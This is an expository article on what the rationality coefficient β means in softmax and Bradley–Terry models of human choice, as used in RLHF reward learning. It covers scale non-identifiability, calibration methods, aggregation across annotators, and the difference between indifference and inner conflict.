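# What the inverse temperature of a noisy-rational human model represents

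## The choice rule and the coefficient in it

The inverse temperature, or rationality coefficient (β), is a number in the standard mathematical model of imperfect human choice. The model describes a person who usually takes the best option and sometimes a worse one, and β sets how closely the person's choices follow the value of the options. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of this family in 1927, and *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveyed the sizeable statistical literature economists had built on such models.

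The noisy-rational model is now also used in reward learning, the branch of AI research in which a system infers what people want from their choices. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of replies from a language model, a second model learns from those comparisons to score replies, and developers use the scores to train the language model further.

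The *chooser* is the person who makes the choices, such as an annotator, someone demonstrating a task to a robot, or a pedestrian crossing a road. The *learner* is the system or analyst that infers a reward from those choices. A reward is a number for how good the chooser considers an option. Researchers mostly agree on the formula that connects rewards to choices, but they disagree about what β represents. A *reading* of β is a claim about what makes it high or low.

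### The rule and its limits

Suppose the chooser faces several options, and option a has reward r(a). The rule gives the probability of choosing a as

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, a included. Computer scientists call this the softmax rule and economists call it the multinomial logit. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and the name "inverse temperature" comes from them: in physics β is proportional to one over the temperature, and a hot system wanders among its states more randomly than a cold one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as a coefficient for how rational the human is.

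The options can be implicit. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the movements the person could have shown the robot, and switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone. This lets the rule cover a great deal of human behaviour, but the learner has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess makes its inference worse.

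With only two options, A and B, the rule shrinks to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

which is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Only the *reward gap*, r(A) − r(B), matters here. Adding ten points to both replies changes nothing.

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so each of J options has probability 1/J whatever its reward. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* adds that if several options tie for the highest reward, they split the probability evenly in this limit and the other options get none. A perfectly rational chooser can therefore still look random when the best options are exactly equal.

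Between the extremes, the handiest quantity is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(β r(A)) / exp(β r(B)). Taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β (r(A) − r(B))

The log-odds of choosing the better option equal β times the reward gap, so β is the slope of the line relating log-odds to the gap. At β = 1, the better option is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the temperature T = 1/β and states that doubling it has the same effect as halving every gap. A labeller who was right 90% of the time on some pair would then be right 75% of the time, because the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.10.

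This β differs from the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. It also differs from the coefficient, also written β, of the penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model near its starting point. A single parameter can combine the two, though. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the β of DPO, a popular training method, is the penalty's scale divided by the scale of the annotators' noise.

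### Why an exponential

Many curves rise from 0 to 1, so the choice of this one needs a reason. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, lists ten earlier derivations and motivations, including one in which the chooser is penalized for gathering information. Jeon and colleagues add one in which the chooser settles for an option that is good enough. The oldest on Pitis's list goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the odds of A over B depend only on the reward gap between them and do not change when other options are added or removed. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, while the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be an exponential, and β is the constant in its exponent. The argument does not determine how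 large β is.

A well-known weakness of the assumption about other options is that it makes the rule handle near-duplicates in a way few people would. Pitis imagines a system choosing among eleven replies of equal reward, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule counts each paraphrase as a separate option, so it gives the group about 91% of the probability and the one reply that differs in substance about 9%.

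The derivation also falls short for pairwise comparisons, the usual format in RLHF, because it requires at least three options. Pitis points out that with only two, any increasing function of the reward gap satisfies Luce's assumption. Making the log-odds linear in the reward gap is therefore a convenient convention, and a learner could use another increasing function without violating the assumption.

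### The same rule from a hidden random term

There is a second route to the formula, and the dispute about β starts on it. Suppose the chooser never errs at all. On each occasion every option has a total value,

r(a) + ε(a)

and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The extra term ε(a) is a random draw, independent for each option, from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for the highest river level in a year. Let the draws have variance π²/(6β²), the expression in the lecture slides *Mixture Models* with µ in place of β. The standard deviation is then about 1.28/β.

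The chooser picks A when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The difference between two independent Gumbel draws of equal spread follows the logistic distribution. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this fact to recover the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a logistic variable with scale 1/β falls below the gap is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), which is the two-option rule again. The softmax over more than two options follows from the same assumption.

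A large β now means that the random term has little spread, and a small β means that it often outweighs the reward. Other noise distributions give similar models. Thurstone's model, for example, uses normally distributed noise. In that model, a reply that wins 70% of the time leads in reward by 0.52 standard deviations of the difference between the two noise terms.

The mathematics does not determine what ε represents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as a disturbance in how the human perceives the value of an option. On that account, a person who picks B over a better A has made a mistake by their own standards. But ε could equally be a part of the value that the chooser sees clearly and the analyst has not measured. Then B was the correct choice on that occasion, and it looks random only because the analyst lacks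 information. Both accounts predict the same choice probabilities from the same β.

Mixtures are also possible and probably common. *Dissecting the random component of utility* treats the random term as a sum of several sources of variation, including differences between people that the analyst cannot see. It also reviews empirical research suggesting that the variance is unlikely to stay constant between people, or within one person over time. If that is right, a single β for a whole pool of annotators averages over people and times with different variances.

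### How a learner uses the rule

A learner uses the rule to infer a reward function from recorded choices. It computes how probable those choices would be if a candidate reward function were true, which is the candidate's *likelihood*, and prefers candidates with a higher likelihood. In the Bayesian version, which Jeon and colleagues set out, the learner starts with a prior belief over reward functions, multiplies it by the likelihood of each choice and rescales. Large RLHF systems more often look for the one reward function with the highest likelihood. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that for a reward that is linear in features of the replies, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. Their formula contains no β, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that leaving it out is the same as assuming β = 1.

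The higher the assumed β, the more strongly a single choice changes the learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that A is better by one unit of reward or that B is, and thinks them equally likely. The chooser then picks A. The learner's belief that A is better rises to 52% if it assumes β = 0.1, to 73% if it assumes β = 1, and to 99.3% if it assumes β = 5. In the limit of infinite β, Jeon and colleagues describe each choice as a hard constraint that rules out every reward function on which some other option would have been better.

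A chooser's mistake misleads a learner more when the learner assumes a high β. If A is better but the first choice is B, the learner at β = 5 becomes 99.3% sure that B is better, while the learner at β = 0.1 barely changes its estimate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. It also proves that if the chooser never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting candidates at any assumed β. The paper argues from these results that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it.

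That is fair, but the guarantee for low values is weak near zero, where almost every candidate fits almost equally well. A cautious learner needs more data, though it does catch up if the choices continue. After 100 choices, 70 for A and 30 for B, the learner at β = 0.1 is 98% sure that A is better, because the small effects of the 40 extra choices for A add up.

### One annotator, one pair, a hundred choices

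The seventy-to-thirty count can serve as a test case for the readings. One annotator sees the same two replies on 100 occasions, with no memory of earlier answers, and picks A 70 times. The log-odds are ln(70/30) = ln(7/3) = 0.85. If the occasions are independent, the 95% range from sampling error alone is roughly 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to a long-run rate for A between 60% and 78%.

Real datasets usually hold only a few judgments per pair, often from different people, so disagreement between annotators is mixed with each annotator's own inconsistency. Showing one person the same pair repeatedly isolates that person's inconsistency. Here the inconsistency is high but plausible. Two of this annotator's answers, drawn at random, match about 58% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human comparisons, agreed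 72.6% of the time across pairs both easy and hard.

A learner that assumes β = 1 will record that A is better by 0.85 units of reward and move on. Whether it should depends on where the thirty choices of B came from, and 0.85 is open to six readings:

- Near-indifference: the annotator values the two replies almost equally, so that very little is enough to tip a choice either way.
- Cognitive noise: the annotator does prefer A and sometimes misjudges, which is close to the standard practice that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes, with β as a fixed measure of the "overall noisiness of human feedback".
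- Expertise: the annotator can only partly tell which reply is better, and a more skilled one would pick A more often, in line with *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), where the corresponding term reflects a teacher's "rationality or expertise".
- Effort: the annotator could have picked A nearly every time but did not spend the work, β being on this view the energy that a person puts into finding out which option pays, as *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains it.
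- Model confidence: β belongs to the learner and expresses how far it trusts its own model of the annotator, so a low value is an admission that the model fits this person badly.
- Omitted features: the annotator had a good reason for each choice, and the reasons lay in *hidden context*, such as the use they had in mind for the reply that day, which the learner's reward model never received.

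## Near-indifference and the scale of the reward

On the near-indifference reading, the annotator chose B thirty times because they value A only slightly more than B. How small a difference this is depends on the unit of reward, which the softmax rule does not specify.

### The scaling proof

Take any reward function r and any β. Multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by the same number. The exponent for option a becomes

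(β/c) × (c × r(a)) = β r(a)

which is what it was before. Every term in the rule keeps its value, so every choice probability does too, for any number of options and any c. Two learners could watch the same person for years, one using the original values and the other the rescaled ones, and their predictions would never differ. Choices therefore fix only the product of β and the reward gap, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two.

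For the annotator who picks A 70 times in 100, the product of β and the reward gap is 0.85. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.85, one that assumes β = 0.25 infers 3.39, and one that assumes β = 5 infers 0.17. The count fits a careless person judging something important as well as it fits a careful person judging something trivial. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) describe the same ambiguity in competitive games in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Assuming a different noise distribution does not remove the ambiguity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, with normally distributed noise, multiplying the rewards and the spread of the noise by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged.

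Analysts usually respond by setting the coefficient to 1. Bierlaire warns that a coefficient nobody can estimate still exists, and that this matters once someone applies the model. Often it matters little, because changing c multiplies all expected rewards by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the options and the choice between gambles unchanged. The scale becomes important when the learner weighs the reward against a quantity from elsewhere. Suppose an assistant is about to send B but could first check with the annotator, and its designers set the penalty for checking at one unit of reward. Checking is never worth the penalty if A is better by 0.85, but it may well be if A is better by 3.39.

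### Erratic choice as a small gap

The near-indifference reading resolves the ambiguity by convention. It fixes β at one value, normally 1, for every pair and occasion, and attributes all differences in consistency to the reward gap. The gap then equals the log-odds of the choice, which are 0 for an even split and 4.60 for an option chosen 99 times in 100.

Most reward models in RLHF leave β out of the formula, whatever their developers believe about annotators. Fang and colleagues point out that when annotators split over a pair, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the split only by shrinking the margin between the two rewards.

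Testing the convention takes at least three options, because any split between two options corresponds to some reward gap. With three, the gaps must add up. If the annotator picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the log-odds of A over C should be 1.69, which means picking A over C about 84% of the time. If the annotator picks A over C only 70% of the time, no constant β fits with one reward per option. A result near 84% would support a constant β, but it would support β = 0.25 just as well as β = 1.

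Seventy choices of A in 100 show that the reward gap between A and B is small compared with the noise in this person's choices. This doesn't show that the person is indifferent, meaning they would hardly mind getting B. That conclusion also requires an assumption about how large the noise is, because someone torn between strong reasons on both sides could produce the same count.

### Distances from frequencies

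On this reading, erratic choices give the learner information that consistent ones don't. If a chooser always takes A over B and B over C, the learner can infer the order of the rewards but not the distances between them, because rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and rewards of 100, 2 and 1 both fit this behaviour.

Now suppose the chooser picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 and 2.20, so the step from C to B is 5.4 times as large as the step from B to A. β multiplies both steps, so it cancels from the ratio as long as it is the same for both pairs. The ratio matters when there is risk, because the order of the options alone doesn't determine when a gamble is worth taking. A system that can either deliver B for certain or gamble between A and C should gamble only if the chance of getting A is above 84%.

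Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version for comparisons between stretches of behaviour. A learner that knows β and has unlimited softmax comparisons between stretches of any length can work out the exact reward of every step possible in the environment. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale, and in some environments they determine only the order of the rewards and the position of zero. If β is unknown, the scaling proof applies again, and the learner can work out the rewards only up to a common factor.

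Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the precise form of the noise. A chooser who errs in one comparison in ten, whatever the gap, picks the better option 90% of the time on every pair, so the frequencies again give only the order of the options. Smaller changes to the assumed noise can also alter the inferred distances a good deal when the splits are very lopsided. Under Thurstone's normal noise, rates of 60% and 90% imply a ratio of 5.1 between the steps, close to the 5.4 above. But rates of 60% and 99.9% imply a ratio of 12 under normal noise and 17 under the softmax rule.

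Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that a softmax chooser can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than a perfectly rational one. They also simulated choosers in 20 small random decision problems, with 64 candidate reward functions in each. After 30 steps of behaviour, a learner watching a chooser with β = 10 had more accurate beliefs about the reward than a learner watching a rational chooser. The learner knew exactly how each chooser made decisions, which no learner knows about a real person.

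The benefit has a limit, because a chooser with β = 0 gives no information. If β is known, a fixed number of comparisons gives the smallest percentage error in the estimated reward gap when the better option wins about 92% of the time. At 99.9%, the chooser will probably pick the better option in all of a hundred choices, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest fix is to normalise the reward. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer the weight a user gives to each of several qualities of a text or caption. They require the weights to sum to 1 and estimate a temperature alongside them. Virk and colleagues fix the norm of the reward parameter vector at a constant. If that constant is ten times too large, the estimated temperature is too, but the relative sizes of the rewards are still correct. In their simulated games, the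 error in relative sizes stayed low for constants from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The method fails if every choice is an even split, because a reward of zero and a β of zero then explain the data equally well.

Normalising the reward gives a value for β, but that value depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The learner needs information beyond the choices themselves to determine how large a gap in reward really is.

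One option is a calibration task in which the learner already knows the reward. If a person earns one point for A and nothing for B, and picks A 90% of the time, then β is 2.20 per point. The learner then uses this value for choices whose rewards it does not know, assuming the person is equally consistent in both settings. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, a small marketing study, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. One subject picked the redder of two boxes 6,100 times, and the experimenters knew exactly how red each box was. The subject made fewer errors as the difference grew, so the experimenters could measure a slope per unit of red. But the same difference is easier to see in some parts of the colour range than in others, so a slope measured around one shade may not hold around another. If consistency changes within such a simple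 task, a β measured in a points game may be a poor estimate of β for judgments about essays.

Payments are a second option. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a planner who asks households to compare ways of shifting their electricity use. Their main analysis sets every household's β to 1. An appendix shows how to estimate it instead: offer the same allocation twice with two different payments. The cost of the allocation cancels, and the probability of taking the higher payment is

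1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payment))

so β comes out per unit of money. Suppose the annotator takes an extra euro 80% of the time. Then β is 1.39 per euro, and the log-odds of 0.85 between the two replies correspond to a gap of 61 cents.

This method's weak point is that it assumes the annotator is as erratic about money as about replies. When two offers differ only in the payment, nearly everyone takes the larger one, so the estimated β is enormous and the gap between the replies appears to be worth almost nothing. It is safer to include the payment in the original comparison, which the equations of Landolt and colleagues also allow. The learner increases a payment attached to B until the annotator picks A and B equally often. At that point the payment equals the gap, whatever β is, and the rate at which the choices shift as the payment changes around that point gives β per euro.

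Both versions assume that a second euro is worth as much as the first and that the chooser has a personal stake in the outcome. The assumption of a personal stake fits a household that has to move its laundry to the night. It fits an annotator less well, because annotators judge replies meant for strangers and may not be willing to give up any money to see A win.

Ratings can also supply a unit if they have fixed anchors. In the model of Fang and colleagues, each reply has an average utility r and a spread s. The learner records how often the reply clears two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be those two frequencies, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then

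s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply clears the lower one 90% of the time and the higher one 60% of the time, the z values are 1.28 and 0.25, which give a spread s of 0.97 and an average utility r of 1.25. A single threshold τ would give only the ratio of r − τ to s, so the earlier ambiguity would remain. The second threshold adds a unit, the distance between the two. Multiplying r and s by c now changes the predicted frequencies, because the thresholds stay fixed.

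This approach depends on the thresholds staying fixed. Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. Their method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences, which is good evidence that the extra labels are useful. But the unit of reward came from another scoring system, and nobody has shown that it matches a fixed amount of value to a person.

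Human raters use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments on a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that a common scale from 0 to 100 does not make people's scores comparable, because one rater may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Shared endpoints would help, and the paper suggests that machine translation might provide them by marking one reference translation as correct and another as incorrect.

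### The unit of β

The exponent in the softmax rule has to be a pure number, so β has the unit "one over reward", such as per point, per euro or per threshold distance. The annotator's β of 1.39 per euro is the same as 0.0139 per euro cent, and the change of unit does not change the behaviour.

Values of β can be compared across tasks only if the rewards share a unit. A β of 5 in a driving task and a β of 0.5 in a summarising task therefore do not show that people drive more rationally than they summarise. Log-odds have no unit, so a learner can compare them across tasks, but they depend on both the chooser's consistency and the size of the reward gaps between options in each task.

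Developers face this problem when they combine tasks. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-writing agents on comparisons between attempts at the same task. Because the fitted scores have no common scale across tasks, the method subtracts each group's average and divides by its standard deviation. This makes each group's own spread the unit, so near-identical attempts end up scored about as far apart as very different ones. The marketing study describes the same problem for groups of customers. A larger coefficient in one market may mean a stronger preference or more decisive answers, and the coefficient alone does not show which. The problem does not arise within a single model, where everything shares one scale.

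### Counting several people together

With several choosers, the scaling proof applies to each of them separately. A learner can multiply one person's rewards by any positive number and divide that person's β by the same number without changing anyone's choice probabilities. But this does change the group's average rewards, and can change which option has the highest average.

Suppose three annotators compare A and B many times. The first picks A 99% of the time, and the other two pick B 80% of the time. The verdict depends on what the learner holds fixed:

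| Assumption | What the learner infers | Better option on average |
|---|---|---|
| β is 1 for everyone | A gap of 4.60 in favour of A, and two gaps of 1.39 in favour of B | A |
| Everyone's gap has the same size | β is 3.3 times as high for the first annotator as for the others | B |
| Everyone has the same reward | A is better, and β is 0 for the second and third annotators | A |

If β is fixed at 1 for everyone, the two erratic annotators are treated as having mild preferences, which one strong preference outweighs. If everyone shares one reward and β varies, the same two people are treated as unreliable. The best fit with nonnegative β then sets their β to 0, so their choices count as random and have no effect on the estimated reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses β in this second way, as a measure of annotators' ability. That is sensible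 when a question has a correct answer, but it treats a minority taste as a lack of skill.

A learner that does not know who made which choice has only the pooled result, in which A won 46% of the votes, and concludes that B is better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks options by how often they win, which can differ from the ranking by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from pooled choices without information about the annotators.

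Repeated comparisons by the same person would supply some of that information, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), because they give each person's own win rates. But they are scarce. The paper cites a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Win rates also measure each person's reward gaps in units of that person's own noise, so the learner still has to decide how these units compare between people.

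Echenique and colleagues use response times to get around the shortage of votes. In their model, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts toward the better option, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Strong preferences produce quick answers, so a single timed choice gives information about how strong the preference is. On existing data about choices between sooner and later rewards, their estimate matched one made with the boundary known in advance, while an estimate from choices alone remained biased. But their comparison between people relies on the assumption that everyone has the same boundary, which they call "tantamount to assuming a common temperature".

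Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, openly defend comparing utility between people, building on a proposal that Francis Edgeworth made in 1881. The proposal uses the just-noticeable difference (jnd) as the common unit, meaning the smallest improvement that a person detects with a set probability, typically 75%. At 75%, the softmax rule gives a jnd of ln(3)/β, or about 1.10/β. Dividing each person's rewards by their jnd gives the same relative weights as setting everyone's β to 1, the default in reward modelling. That default therefore amounts to what Argenziano and Gilboa call "one person, one jnd".

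Their main argument rests on the axiom that if a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person cannot tell the difference. They prove that social welfare is then a sum of utilities, with each person's utility weighted by the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. The result fits some common intuitions. For example, it gives a disabled driver the nearer parking space, because a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and a healthy driver may not.

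Argenziano and Gilboa also give a case where the rule seems unfair. A connoisseur notices many differences between a fine wine and an ordinary one, and a layperson notices few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They answer that the layperson could learn to appreciate wine, and that a model covering several periods would sometimes give the layperson the good bottle now for the sake of later enjoyment. This answer works for tastes that people can acquire, but it hardly helps an annotator who chooses erratically because they are reading the responses in a second language. Setting β to 1 gives that annotator's wants less weight, even though the annotator's difficulty is with reading and they may care about the outcome as much as anyone else.

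## Inner conflict and having no preference

A person who chooses each of two options half the time may value them almost equally. A clear example is an annotator choosing between two replies that differ by one comma. But two other states can produce the same even split.

In *inner conflict*, strong considerations favour each option and the chooser has no settled way to weigh them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either the chooser's mother or a thousand strangers. Someone who chooses differently on different days still cares a great deal about the outcome.

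A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who rated the same routine chatbot reply to "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Such different scores for the same reply probably don't reflect a preference.

If all three people choose each option equally often, the softmax rule fits each of them with a reward gap of zero. That predicts their next choice well enough, but it can be a poor basis for action. A system that infers a gap of zero will choose based on any minor difference, such as which option is easier to carry out. The annotator deciding about the comma would accept this, but the person deciding about their mother would be appalled.

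### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish conflict from indifference by asking whether a slight improvement to one option would settle the choice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. To many people it doesn't seem better, so the original careers were not equal.

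Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument in *The possibility of parity*. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out its steps in *Incommensurable Values*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A but not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good either, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B. R. Duncan Luce, whose assumption about odds leads to the softmax rule, had published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

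The argument becomes a test of choosers if a learner records how often they take each option. The percentages here are invented to show the pattern:

| State | A chosen over B | A+ chosen over A | A+ chosen over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Inner conflict | 50% | 90% | about 50% |
| Non-attitude | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule cannot produce the middle row with one β and one reward per option. An even split between A and B means that their rewards are equal, so A+ leads both by the same amount. The log-odds in the last two columns must then be equal whatever the value of β, but the conflicted chooser's are 2.20 in one and about 0 in the other. The rule can fit the bottom row, either with β = 0 or with equal rewards for all three options. Equal rewards, though, represent a lack of opinion as a judgment that the options are equally good.

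A learner could assign each pair of options its own β, high when the options are similar and low when they differ in kind. This fits the middle row, but β then describes the pair as well as the person, and it still doesn't explain why options that differ in kind are hard to compare.

Philosophers disagree about that too. Some hold that one career really is better and we don't know enough to say which. Others blame the vagueness of the word "better", which may have borderline cases just as "bald" does. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish vagueness from true incomparability. Chang thinks the options are comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". The dispute about ignorance matters most for a learner. If the chooser only lacks information, supplying it should settle the choice, whereas a conflicted chooser may know everything relevant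 and still be torn.

### Choosing differently on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ran an experiment close to this test. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries that paid tokens worth five cents each. In one pair, the first lottery paid 17 tokens for certain and the second paid either 17 or 18. The second was worth only half a token more on average, yet no more than 6% of the students varied their answers when asked about this pair repeatedly.

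Other pairs were harder, with no obvious winner. In one, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56. In three of the four hard pairs, the average payouts differed by 5.5 to 7.25 tokens, at least eleven times the gap in the easy case. Yet for each hard pair, between 39% and 51% of the students varied their answers. If reward is the average payout, no constant β fits both results. Attitudes to risk could make the real gaps smaller, but differences in expected utility, which account for those attitudes, did not explain the pattern either.

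Many of the students varied their answers knowingly. In a later part of the experiment, they were told that each question would come three times in a row, yet 71% still gave different answers to at least one question. They had no financial reason to spread their bets across rounds, because only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment. Of the students who varied their answers, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. Of all the students, 29% paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide. On one question with ten times the stakes, half of a new group varied their answers.

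Agranov and Ortoleva concede that a random-utility model could explain the varied answers if the random term changes even between consecutive questions that the person knows are identical. The paid coin flips are harder to explain this way, because an expected-utility maximiser with a random term has a favourite at the moment of choice and shouldn't pay to risk losing it.

*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), a follow-up, measured how far an option can improve before people stop mixing. Students compared a fixed lottery, an even chance of $20 or nothing, with a sure amount that rose from row to row. In every row they could take either option or mix them by setting a probability of getting each. An expected-utility maximiser would mix in one row at most, at the point of exact indifference. On average, the students started mixing when the sure amount was $5.30 and kept mixing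 up to $11.90, more than twice as much.

Inner conflict would explain this, but so would a preference for the mixture itself, which some theories of risk allow. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations, and attributed most mixing to random variation in choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences. The lottery experiments are therefore good evidence that people sometimes randomise on purpose, but weaker evidence that they do so because of inner conflict.

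If the annotator who picked A 70 times in 100 was deliberately randomising, they wanted that proportion, and none of the 30 choices of B was a mistake. More repetitions would let the learner estimate the proportion more precisely, but it need not correspond to any reward gap.

### Keeping the reasons apart

Flanigan and Si build a model in which indifference and conflict are different states. A person has several *priorities*, such as saving as many people as possible or protecting family. Each priority has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For a choice between A and B, let s(A) be the weighted evidence from the priorities that favour A, and s(B) the weighted evidence from those that favour B. The model then uses two quantities:

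total = s(A) + s(B)

balance = s(A) − s(B)

If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the absolute value of the balance is less than a set fraction of the total, the person is conflicted. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose the threshold for the total is 0.05 and the fraction is 0.25. The two replies that differ by a comma might have evidence of 0.01 on each side, which makes the annotator indifferent. The trolley case might have 0.40 on each side, which makes the chooser conflicted. If the evidence for one option then rises by 0.06 in each case, the balance for the replies becomes 0.06 out of 0.08, or 75%, and the choice is clear. The balance for the trolley case becomes 0.06 out of 0.86, or 7%, and the conflict remains. One side would need about 1.67 times as much evidence as the other to end the conflict. The model therefore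 reproduces the small-improvement pattern.

A standard random-utility model uses only the balance, in place of the reward gap in the softmax rule, so both cases give 50% before the improvement. Flanigan and Si prove that such models, including Bradley–Terry, are exactly the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero and every priority can judge each decision separately from the others. With thresholds of zero, the model represents nobody as indifferent or conflicted and treats all hesitation as noise around a definite preference.

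Real people seem to hesitate in the way the fuller model describes. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people compared possible kidney recipients. In 18 of the interviews, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To see what forcing an answer costs, they simulated people who judge which of five candidates should receive something, based on five features. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model and had to recover the weight of each feature. When the simulated person was indifferent or conflicted, they followed one of three rules. The losses are shares of the utility at stake:

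| How the person settles an undecided case | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are probably small enough for a system that makes many routine decisions to tolerate. The estimated weights were less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. These errors matter if someone reads the weights as what the person values. In 38 of 40 runs, for example, people who followed their most important priority appeared to care about it more than they actually did.

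Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say they could not decide. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner's total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after roughly 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice ended at 0.16, even though the simulated people behaved exactly as it assumed, and a learner that discarded the undecided answers ended at 0.34. Undecided answers are useful because they place the evidence in a narrow band, while a choice mainly indicates which side is ahead.

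Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted had almost no further effect on the speed of learning. The distinction still matters for using the result, because the system is free to pick either option when a person is indifferent but not when they are conflicted.

These gains depend on people reporting their indecision accurately. Real annotators might say "I can't decide" to save themselves work, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Their learner also chose its own questions, and the benefit may be smaller when the questions are random.

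In their model, β can also be low because some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, such as a wish that nobody should get too little in the long run. Suppose two goods go to two people in separate decisions. The chooser mostly wants each person to get one, and slightly favours the first person, who is family. When a learner asks about one good alone, the wish for equality supports giving it to whoever doesn't get the other good. That could be either person, so the effects of this wish cancel and only the family tie influences the answer.

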